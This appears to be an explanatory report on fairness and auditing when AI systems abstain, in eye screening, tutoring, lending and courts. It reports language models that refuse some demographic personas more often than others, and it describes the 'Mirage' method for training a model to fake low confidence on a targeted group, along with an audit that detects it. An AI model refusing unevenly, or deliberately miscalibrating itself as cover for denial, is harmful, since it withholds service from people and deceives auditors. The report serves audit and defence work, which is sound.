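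This method doesn't equalise selective risk. Equal "yes" rates may suit a lender, but they are a poor aim for screening when a disease is more common in one group. If 10% of one group's answered cases and 5% of another's have the disease, a model with equal "yes" rates must miss cases in the first group, raise false alarms in the second, or both. Schreuder and Chzhen also warn that they assume somebody handles the declined cases accurately and fairly.

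Setting each group's threshold from its error rate requires labelled cases from that group. Suppose a hospital tests ten groups with the binomial test and 2% ceiling used earlier, and accepts only a 5% risk of approving any bad threshold. It needs at least 263 answers without a mistake from each group, compared with 149 for a single threshold. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups. A hospital that does the same could still miss problems in smaller groups, such as older women of one ethnicity.

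In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set one threshold to keep errors below 10% on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then increased the share of hard questions to half. The error rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with the single threshold, and in none with a separate threshold for each level of difficulty.

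Their full method arranges groups in a hierarchy to help with groups that have little data. The system first tries the threshold for the smallest group a case belongs to. If that group has no approved threshold, or the case falls below it, the system tries the next larger group. The researchers set the larger group's threshold using only the cases that the smaller groups left unanswered, because those tend to be harder.

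The method includes a group only if it has at least 30 labelled cases, but 30 cases are too few to approve a threshold in the main test. With the correction for five groups, each group needs at least 44 answers without a mistake to meet a 10% ceiling on the error rate.

The guarantee also greatly reduced coverage, from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's selective risk fell to 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%, so the method declined many questions it could have answered without exceeding that limit. People in very small groups must share a larger group's threshold, so those with the fewest records still get the weakest guarantee. Salem and colleagues grouped questions by subject and difficulty, and nobody yet knows how well the method works for groups of patients.

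Equalising a statistic between groups can also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections to software that warns university advisers about struggling students. One correction made the software about equally good at recognising successful men and women, but did so by labelling more students "on track", which meant they would no longer appear on an adviser's screen. The share of struggling students given that label rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

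Abstention can also make a model look fairer than it is. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) studied small language models trained to imitate larger ones. One seemed to rely on stereotypes 20 percentage points less often than before, but it had started choosing "unknown" for questions with a clear answer. On questions where it named somebody, the improvement was less than 5 points. Training models on examples of refusal led some to choose "unknown" on up to 95% of science questions, all of which had an answer. A fairness report should therefore give each group's coverage beside its error rate.

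### Pupils and patients whom systems decline more often

A model that rarely declines to answer can still decline much more often for some groups than for others. Pesenti and colleagues found that the rarer class was overrepresented among declined cases at every level of coverage (the share of cases the model answers), and more so when coverage was high. If the same holds for groups of people, then when a system declines very few cases, most of them could come from one small group.

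The tutoring models in *Knowing When to Defer* declined about 20% of predictions. The rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. The rates differed more by age. They were 15–18% for pupils in Years 5 to 8 (roughly ages 9 to 13) and 22–29% for those in Years 9 to 11. The paper suggests this is because older pupils get harder questions. That may be right, though by one of the paper's measures the models were less uncertain on harder questions.

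The models declined least often for the weakest quarter of pupils, at 16–17%. The paper treats this as a good sign, because the models don't pass weak pupils to a teacher by default. But the models can be very confident when they predict failure, so they may be predicting failure for some weak pupils without a teacher checking the prediction. Comparing error rates across the quarters would show whether these predictions are reliable.

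In eye screening, the differences are larger. *Retinograd-AI*, software that checks the quality of images from people with inherited retinal diseases, rated 80% of images from White patients as gradable, compared with 68% for Asian and mixed patients. It rated 39% of images from patients under 15 as gradable, compared with about 80% for those over 30. These patients have rare conditions, so the rates may not apply to diabetic screening.

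*UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, which covers a large British health study, found that participants with ungradable images were older and more deprived than the others, and more likely to be male and non-White. In Scotland's diabetic screening programme, people with ungradable photographs were 72 years old on average (*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*). Of 3,567 such people, 62% had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10% had it, and 28% had ungradable photographs again, so some people face the burden of a declined case repeatedly.

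Many of these patients do not have disease that threatens their sight. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* followed up 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients who had ungradable images and later had an examination with dilated pupils. Such disease was not much more common among them than among other patients. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result excludes patients with ungradable images who never had the later examination.

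The right fix depends on why the photographs are unusable. Cataracts and small pupils can make a photograph hard for both people and software to read, and dilating drops should help if small pupils are the cause. But software can also reject more photographs than a specialist would. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a study in which software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. A clinic could ask a specialist to read a sample of rejected photographs from each group. If the specialist can read far more of one group's photographs than another's, the software needs fixing as well as the camera or the lighting.

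### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Language models can also refuse some users more often than others when the request is the same. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a profile, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Gemma-3-12B refused 7.5 percentage points more often with the Black profile than with the White one, while Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused.

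About 98% of Gemma's refusals were soft, such as asking for the full prompt. The user may only have to send another message, but a test that counted only outright refusals would have missed almost all of these. The Black profile got 630 soft refusals, the White and Singaporean profiles got about 850 between them, and requests with no profile got 95, so stating any identity seems to have mattered. Requests in African American English that didn't state the user's race got only 116.

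Results also vary widely between models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which added 15 sociodemographic personas to prompts, some models never refused with a Black persona and others refused 40% of the time. A deployer can't assume its model behaves like one in a published test. These tests also relied on profiles written by researchers. Real users seldom state their race before asking a question, so the gaps may be smaller in practice.

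Some uneven refusals involve questions that a model perhaps shouldn't answer at all. *VISTA* (2026) asked six older vision models about people in photographs. Four refused no more than 2.2% of the time for any ethnic group. Qwen2-VL refused to answer about 51% of Asian people and 35% of Black people, usually saying that judgements shouldn't be based on appearance. The rule is reasonable, but a model that applies it to only some groups still judges the others by appearance.

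### When a neutral threshold breaks UK law

A lender or court that uses the same uncertainty threshold for everybody may still discriminate unlawfully. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analyse this under the UK's Equality Act 2010 in *Unequal Uncertainty*. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and the law allows almost no justification for it. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty has many causes and isn't a close enough stand-in for race or sex.

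Indirect discrimination is a greater risk than direct discrimination. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

A lender may use a model to predict whether applicants will repay. Past discrimination has left some groups with thin or patchy credit records, so the model's predictions for them are less certain. If the lender hides uncertain predictions, more applicants from those groups go to a loan officer who decides without the model. They wait longer, and the result depends more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this is a particular disadvantage in law, even if the officer approves the loan.

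The lender could reply that it wants to avoid mistakes. It would then have to show that unaided officers make fewer mistakes on these applications, and that less discriminatory methods would not work. The alternatives include recalibrating the model, setting a separate threshold for each group, and selective friction, which shows the prediction with a warning.

Correcting the scores in the two-group example would make the system decline more of group B. The model's predictions for B with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 are right only 89.5% of the time, so correcting the scores would put those 200 cases below the threshold. Separate thresholds by race would treat applicants differently because of their race, which might itself be direct discrimination, so a lender should take legal advice before using them.

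In the second case study, a judge sees a prediction of whether an offender will commit another crime. Women and some ethnic minorities may be underrepresented in the data, so the system would hide their scores more often. This could help or harm them, depending on how well the judge decides without a score, and a harsher sentence does far more damage than a delayed loan.

Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before they buy or use such a tool. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof of bias. A public body should therefore ask a supplier how well calibrated the model is for each group. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

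#### The case for showing the prediction

Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction because everyone stays in the same process and the decision-maker keeps the information. They claim only that it is legally preferable, and say that nobody yet knows whether it leads to better decisions.

The main danger is that people follow a wrong prediction despite the warning. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing if the report containing them carried five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool, and the score still influences them once they have seen it.

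Warnings could also hurt people whose outcomes the model predicts correctly. If it predicts that an applicant will repay but marks the prediction as uncertain, a prejudiced or cautious loan officer has a reason to refuse the loan. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that most decisions to override an algorithm either were no better than chance or favoured groups that already had an advantage. Sargeant and colleagues present this as evidence about lenders, although the research was on American bail judges.

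That finding also weakens the case for abstention, since abstention leaves the whole decision to the same people. The experiments on withheld predictions don't settle the question either, because they involved clinicians and volunteers looking at photographs, and many of the predictions were wrong. On this evidence, friction is easier to defend in court but may not be fairer to borrowers or defendants. A lender could test its fairness by randomly hiding some uncertain predictions, showing others with a warning, and comparing refusals and later defaults between the two groups.

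Data protection law complicates the choice. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK organisations can make many decisions entirely by machine if they provide safeguards, including a right to contest the decision. The safeguards don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A lender could therefore use selective friction mainly to avoid the safeguards, while an officer approves whatever the screen shows. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording whether the officer agreed with the prediction and why.

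### How liability for bias can reduce access

Penalising biased systems can also lead professionals to use them less for the people the penalty is meant to protect. In *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) study this with an economic model based on a US rule against discriminatory use of clinical algorithms. A firm chooses how accurate to make an AI system for two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A physician then decides for each patient whether to consult the system. The physician is liable if the system is less accurate for disadvantaged patients and the physician follows a wrong recommendation for one of them.

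A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the right treatment has a value of 100 to the patient, and consulting the AI always subtracts 5. The AI is right 90% of the time for advantaged patients and 85% for disadvantaged ones. If a physician's own choice of treatment has probability m of being right, following the AI for an advantaged patient adds 100 × (0.90 − m) on average, so consulting it is worthwhile when m is below 0.85. For a disadvantaged patient, m must be below 0.80.

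If the physician also faces a liability of 100 for following a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient, the expected liability is 15, so the limit falls from 80% to 65%. If the physician's certainty is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the physician consults the AI for 70% of advantaged patients. For disadvantaged patients, the liability reduces the share from 60% to 30%. When the physician chooses not to consult the AI, the patient goes without its answer, just as if the AI had abstained.

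As liability rises further, the trend reverses. Because the firm earns money each time a physician uses the system, it invests more in accuracy for disadvantaged patients and may make the system equally accurate for both groups. If it does, the special liability no longer applies, and physicians use the system more.

Luan and colleagues also find that requiring equal accuracy can hurt both groups. The firm may meet the requirement by making the system much less accurate for advantaged patients and only slightly more accurate for the others. These results come from a theoretical model, with no data on real physicians, and depend on assumptions about costs and payments. Still, they suggest checking how often physicians use a system for each group, as well as how accurate it is.

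Hospitals could respond to liability in the same way, by raising the confidence threshold for the group for which errors carry the greater legal risk. This would lower the system's selective risk for that group but send more of the group's patients to the fallback.

### When passing on the burden is unfair

A deployer can more fairly leave people with the burden of a declined case if they have consented to it. Someone who chooses a free app over a paid adviser, knowing that the app sometimes won't answer, has accepted some inconvenience. A hospital patient or loan applicant may not know that a threshold exists, and disclosing it in the terms of service changes little if the only alternative is no service. Consent means more if people know how often the system declines cases like theirs and can ask for a human from the start, as Doctronic's patients can.

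The alternatives a patient has when the model declines matter at least as much. A threshold that is fair to a patient with a specialist down the corridor can be unfair to one who would lose a day's pay to see a specialist.

Who profits also matters. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example saves £10 on every scan the system answers. With one threshold for both groups, it saves £8,000 on group A and £5,000 on group B, but B has 500 of the 700 declined cases. If the hospital keeps all the money, B's patients bear most of the burden of a service that helps them less. Spending £10 on transport for each declined patient would cost £7,000 and still leave the hospital £6,000 better off.

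A deployer may benefit from declining some cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could use uncertainty as a pretext for declining people they would rather not serve. A bank could send applicants from poor districts to a slow queue and wait for them to give up. The paper recommends reporting results for each group and documenting what happens to declined cases. An auditor could also check the predictions the bank withheld. If they were right about as often as the ones it used, uncertainty was probably not the real reason for declining those people.

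The main argument for declining these cases is that a wrong answer would harm the same people more. This is true for the part of group B with scores between 0.80 and 0.90, where 22% of answers are wrong. For these patients, the average loss is 22 if the model answers and 15.2 if it declines, even if only 30% of them attend their referral. Giving them unreliable answers to make coverage look equal would leave them worse off.

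The argument doesn't justify every threshold, though. Between 0.90 and 0.95, answering costs 10.5, so the hospital should answer group B's cases in that range unless it improves attendance. The argument also assumes that the model and the fallback stay as they are. It can justify declining a patient's scan today, but not leaving group B with a poorly trained model and a distant clinic if the developer or hospital could afford to improve them.

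## Checking an abstention policy in use

A system that declines many cases can look more accurate than it is if its developer reports results only for the cases the system answered. Anyone judging an abstention policy needs to know what happened to the declined cases, both in studies before launch and in the deployer's records afterwards.

### How leaving out declined cases flatters a system

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The tool can't grade the photographs of 150 patients, and 25 of those patients have the disease. Among the rest, it finds 69 of the 75 with the disease and clears 713 of the 775 without it. Its accuracy depends on how the clinic counts the 150:

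| How the clinic counts ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 69 of 75 (92%) | 713 of 775 (92%) |
| As positive, because it refers them all | 94 of 100 (94%) | 713 of 900 (79%) |
| As negative, because nobody follows them up | 69 of 100 (69%) | 838 of 900 (93%) |

The 94% sensitivity holds only if every referred patient attends and the specialist misses nothing. If 29% attend, as in Monrovia, about seven of the 25 get a diagnosis and sensitivity falls to 76%.

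Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of CT scans for bladder cancer, 15% of which were inconclusive. Leaving those out gave a specificity of 100%, and 99% of positive results were correct. But patients with an inconclusive scan would still have needed an invasive examination, so it is fairer to count those scans as positive. Specificity then falls to 83%, and only 58% of positive results are correct.

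FDA's nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against discarding unclear results. It suggests calculating accuracy twice, once with those results counted as positive and once as negative, as in the last two rows of the table. It also asks researchers to account for everyone they tested.

STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, includes an item on how researchers handled indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* explains that item and encourages researchers to report how often such results occur and why. It also describes a worst-case count that treats every indeterminate result as an error, which gives a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 79% in its example. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and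 colleagues, 2025) adapts the checklist for AI and keeps the item.

Many researchers don't follow the advice on reporting inconclusive results. Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of 1,156 studies adequately reported whether they had any. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than 20% of 114 studies in *European Radiology* from 2015 and 2019 explained how they handled inconclusive results.

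The practice is common in eye screening too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* excluded 107 of 865 patients for poor images before calculating accuracy, 84 because one of the two products under test had rejected their images. In Liberia, Sam and colleagues left ungradable images out of their accuracy figures, so a patient with serious retinopathy and ungradable photographs would not have counted as a missed case.

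*Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, which pools results from many studies, defends excluding images the AI couldn't grade, on the grounds that they could distort the assessment of the AI. That is reasonable for measuring how well software reads good photographs, but a clinic also has to deal with bad ones. The Australian study *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* took a better approach. Its researchers decided in advance to count as positive any image the AI couldn't grade, because Australian guidelines recommend referring these patients.

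### A silent trial before launch

In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output, so it can't affect care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which children with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. In the original test, an obstructed kidney scored higher than an unobstructed one 90% of the time. In the silent trial, this fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the model classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

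The team first suspected differences in the children's ages and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for these barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to 85%, and a retrained model reached 91% in a second silent trial. Without the first trial, staff could have discovered the fault only after children had needless tests or operations.

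If a system can abstain, the trial should also measure how often and why it declines, and how many cases an hour each reviewer would receive. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team used its silent-phase results to choose the system's settings and prepare safety documents. A hospital could choose the confidence threshold for abstaining the same way.

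A silent trial also lets the hospital compare the model with its staff, because staff decide every case without the model's help. The hospital can record the answers the model would have withheld. But staff don't see the model's abstentions during the trial, so the hospital needs a separate test to find out whether they would mistake an abstention for an all-clear.

A supplier's statement that it ran a silent trial means little without the details. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review found researchers run these trials in hugely different ways and lack clear guidelines.

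### A log of every declined case

After launch, the software should create a log entry automatically whenever it abstains, because staff who are too busy to handle a case may also be too busy to record it. Each entry should include:

- the time, site, device, model version and threshold
- the reason for abstaining, and any prediction and score the system withheld
- the person responsible for the case and their deadline
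- when that person decided, what they decided and what later happened to the patient

The reason for an abstention determines what staff should do next. Shinkins and colleagues distinguish invalid results, such as a spoiled sample, from valid results that are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Repeating the test may fix the first kind but usually gives the same result for the second. If a log records both as "indeterminate", a clinic can't use it to decide whether to buy a better camera or hire another specialist.

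Waiting times can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Suppose staff decide 60 of 100 cases the model declined after an average of three days, and the other 40 are still open after three months. That average leaves out the patients who waited longest. The share of declined cases decided by the deadline is a better measure, and here it is at most 60%.

The outcome field should separate "healthy" from "never seen". The totals should add up, with every patient screened recorded as answered or declined, and every declined case as decided, waiting or lost. The STARD-AI checklist includes an item on whether researchers store a system's outputs in a form that others can audit. Deployers should store their declined cases in such a form too.

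### Random review of answered and declined cases

A log of declined cases omits the cases that a system should have declined but answered. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* describes software that accepted every image, although human checkers judged 18.6% of them ungradable. The software missed five of 19 patients with retinopathy, and the checkers had rejected images from two of those five. The numbers are small, but a log of declined cases would have been empty, with no sign of a problem.

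The deployer needs to check a random sample of answered cases against the best available test. Suppose a system labels 1,000 patients "diseased" and 9,000 "healthy". The hospital examines all 1,000 and confirms disease in 900. It also examines 300 of the "healthy" patients at random and finds disease in three.

Adding these up gives a sensitivity of 900 out of 903, or 99.7%, which is far too high. Each of the 300 patients represents 30, so the three misses suggest about 90 among all the "healthy" patients, and sensitivity is about 91%. The FDA guidance warns about this error, called verification bias. The corrected figure is still uncertain because the sample contains only three misses, and the true sensitivity could be from about 78% to 98%.

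A second sample should come from the cases the model declined, to check whether the people who decided them were right and whether the recorded reasons were correct. Reviewers should record their own decision before they see the model's prediction or the first person's decision.

### Coverage and error by site and over time

An overall figure can hide poor results at one clinic. If one clinic sends three quarters of the cases and has 90% coverage, and a second sends the rest and has 50%, overall coverage is 80%. The FDA guidance recommends reporting results by site and by relevant patient group.

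Differences between devices matter as well. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model mainly on images from dermatologists' magnifying instruments, then tested it on smartphone photographs. Its classification score, which weights each diagnosis equally, fell from 74% to 55%. Its calibration also got worse, and it could answer a smaller share of cases.

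A deployer can track daily how often a model declines to answer, but the model's errors may take months to appear. Suppose the model receives 500 cases a month at one site and normally declines 20% of them. By chance alone, the monthly rate would fall outside a range of about 16% to 24% in about one month out of 20. Across 20 such sites, those limits would produce about one false alarm a month. Wider limits of roughly 15% and 25% would produce fewer than one a year.

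The random reviews have to continue even when coverage is steady, because a model can be confidently wrong about new kinds of cases.

### When to reset the threshold

The deployer should write down before launch what will make it reconsider the threshold. Otherwise managers may lower it whenever the queue gets long, which clears the queue by giving people riskier answers. Sensible triggers include:

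- a decline rate outside the wider limits at any site
- too many errors in the random review of answers
- a new camera, model version or group of patients
- a change in the fallback, such as a specialist leaving or more patients missing appointments

For the second trigger, suppose the error ceiling is 2% and the hospital reviews 300 answers a month. If the true error rate were exactly 2%, the hospital would find 11 or more errors in only about 4% of months. Eleven errors should therefore prompt action, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly reviews is nearly 40%. A sensible first step is to review more answers immediately and, if errors could be serious, to send all cases to people in the meantime.

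The remedy should depend on the cause. For example, a dirty lens needs cleaning, because a higher threshold would only increase the number of declined cases. Any new threshold has to pass the binomial test too.

These triggers are suggestions, not established practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on clinical AI after it has been built, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

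### The missing-outcome problem

When a system declines a case, the deployer sees only the result of the human decision. Sometimes that is enough to score the withheld prediction. If a doctor orders a biopsy, the result shows whether the model would have been right, but if the doctor sends the patient home without further tests, nobody may ever find out. Treatment can also make the prediction hard to check, because early antibiotics may prevent sepsis that would otherwise have developed.

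In lending, missing outcomes can leave the default rate very uncertain. Suppose a model declines to decide on 200 loan applications. An officer approves 120 of them, and 12 of those borrowers default. Nobody knows whether the other 80 applicants would have repaid. The default rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 6%, if all 80 would have repaid, to 46%, if none would. Scoring the model only on the 120 approved loans would be misleading because the officer probably chose the safer applicants.

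Using the officer's decision as the right answer doesn't solve this, because it measures only agreement, as Utah's prescription results do.

A better solution is to find out the correct answer for a random sample of cases. The FDA guidance describes giving the best available test to a random subset of patients when testing everyone is impractical. In eye screening, that test could be a free examination with dilating drops, which carries little risk. A lender could approve a few small loans at random among the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it would have to accept some losses.

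*AI as an intervention* recommends another method, off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. One common version gives extra weight to rare choices. If a system answered a random one in ten of the cases where its confidence was 85%, each answered case would count ten times. But a system with a fixed 90% threshold never answers those cases, so there are no answers to weight. The deployer would need to let it answer a few at random, which is acceptable only where a wrong answer does little harm or a person checks the answer first.

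Some declined cases have no prediction to score. If the software rejects a blurred photograph before analysing it, the deployer can measure only how well the fallback worked.

### When a deployer fakes uncertainty

A lender can use uncertainty as a pretext for turning away customers it doesn't want. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how the lender could build that pretext into its model.

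Their method, called Mirage, trains the model normally on most people. For the targeted group, it trains the model to give the right answer only a small lead. If there are C possible answers, the target probabilities are:

right answer: ε + (1 − ε) / C

each wrong answer: (1 − ε) / C

With two possible answers, "repay" and "default", setting ε to 0.2 makes the model assign 60% probability to the right answer and 40% to the wrong one. The model still chooses correctly, so checking its accuracy would reveal nothing wrong. But a lender with an 80% confidence threshold would decline almost everyone in the group.

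In one test, the targets were people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The manipulated model was correct for 94% of them, compared with 92% of everyone, yet its confidence for them was meant to be around 60%.

#### How the audit works

Confidential Guardian tests for this mismatch. An auditor supplies cases with known outcomes, and the system sorts them into bins by the model's confidence. In each bin, it compares average confidence with accuracy. If average confidence is 60% and 94 of 100 predictions are right, the gap is 34 percentage points. The model fails if the gap in any bin exceeds a tolerance set by the auditor.

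A lender may not want to reveal its model, so the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about information while keeping that information secret. The lender first commits to one model, which it can't change afterward. It then proves that the confidence scores came from that model and that the calculation was correct. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

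The researchers tested the attack on five datasets. Average calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over all cases:

| Dataset | Average error before and after the attack | Error in the targeted bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 3.3% and 9.1% | 37% | 0.03 seconds |
| Loans | 0.9% and 2.9% | 11% | 0.42 seconds |
| Income | 1.1% and 2.3% | 9% | 0.73 seconds |
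| Everyday images | 6.6% and 18.2% | 58% | up to 333 seconds |
| Faces | 6.7% and 17.3% | 33% | 333 seconds |

Manipulation at least doubled the average error every time, but it is hard to choose a limit for that error. Rabanser and colleagues give 1% to 3% as an example of a realistic range. A 3% limit on the average would have passed the manipulated loan and income models and failed the honest models for both image datasets. Checking each bin, as the audit does, works better for loans and income, where the errors in the targeted bins were far above 3%. An auditor still has to find out how large the errors in individual bins usually are in honest models of the same kind.

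The result for everyday images probably makes detection look easier than it is. The attack targeted 1% of the images, and changing the model's confidence on so few images can't raise the average error by more than two percentage points. The error rose by nearly 12 points, so the retraining must have disturbed the model's confidence on other images too. A more careful attacker might cause a much smaller rise.

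#### What the audit can miss

The auditor's cases must include enough people from the targeted group. When the researchers removed those people from the test data, the attack became much harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't know whom the lender is targeting needs a large and varied set of cases.

A failed audit is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, because an honest lender's model can also be badly calibrated. A lender could pass the audit with a well-calibrated model and still give some groups a worse fallback, or use a different model for real customers from the one it committed to. Preventing that substitution would require proofs for real decisions as well as for the audit.

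The proofs are slow for large models. At the reported speeds on a laptop, checking the 9,000 loan cases would take about an hour, and checking the 4,741 faces would take 18 days.

A regulator that can inspect the lender's records could start with the simpler check of whether withheld predictions were wrong more often than the others. In *Knowing When to Defer*, declined predictions had 1.45 to 1.60 times the error rate of the others, and a higher error rate at every level of question difficulty. In the manipulated loan model, the error rate was about 6% for the targeted group and 8% overall. The regulator would have to check each group separately, since a small number of false abstentions could go unnoticed among genuine ones. It would also need to know who repaid, so past loans would be more useful than recent refusals.

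### What a deployer should disclose

A deployer should tell users, such as patients or loan applicants:

- that a model will assess their case and may give no answer
- how often it declines cases like theirs, and the usual reasons
- that no answer doesn't mean good news
- who will decide instead, by what date, and whom to phone if that date passes
- what the next step will cost them, and how to ask for a person from the start

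It should tell staff:

- what each reason for abstaining means and what to do about it
- how many similar declined cases turned out to have the condition
- whether the system is withholding a prediction, and whether they can see it
- who is responsible for each declined case, and the deadline
- which sites, devices and groups have unusually low coverage or high error rates
- any change to the model or threshold, before it takes effect

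It should give regulators:

- the number of cases received, answered, declined, decided by a person, still waiting and lost, for each site and month
- accuracy with declined cases counted as positive and then as negative, with the numbers behind each percentage
- coverage, error rates and waiting times for each group
- the threshold, the reasons for choosing it, who approved it and every later change
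- the method, sample size and results of each random review
- the withheld predictions, with outcomes where known
- the triggers for resetting the threshold, and what the deployer did each time one was met
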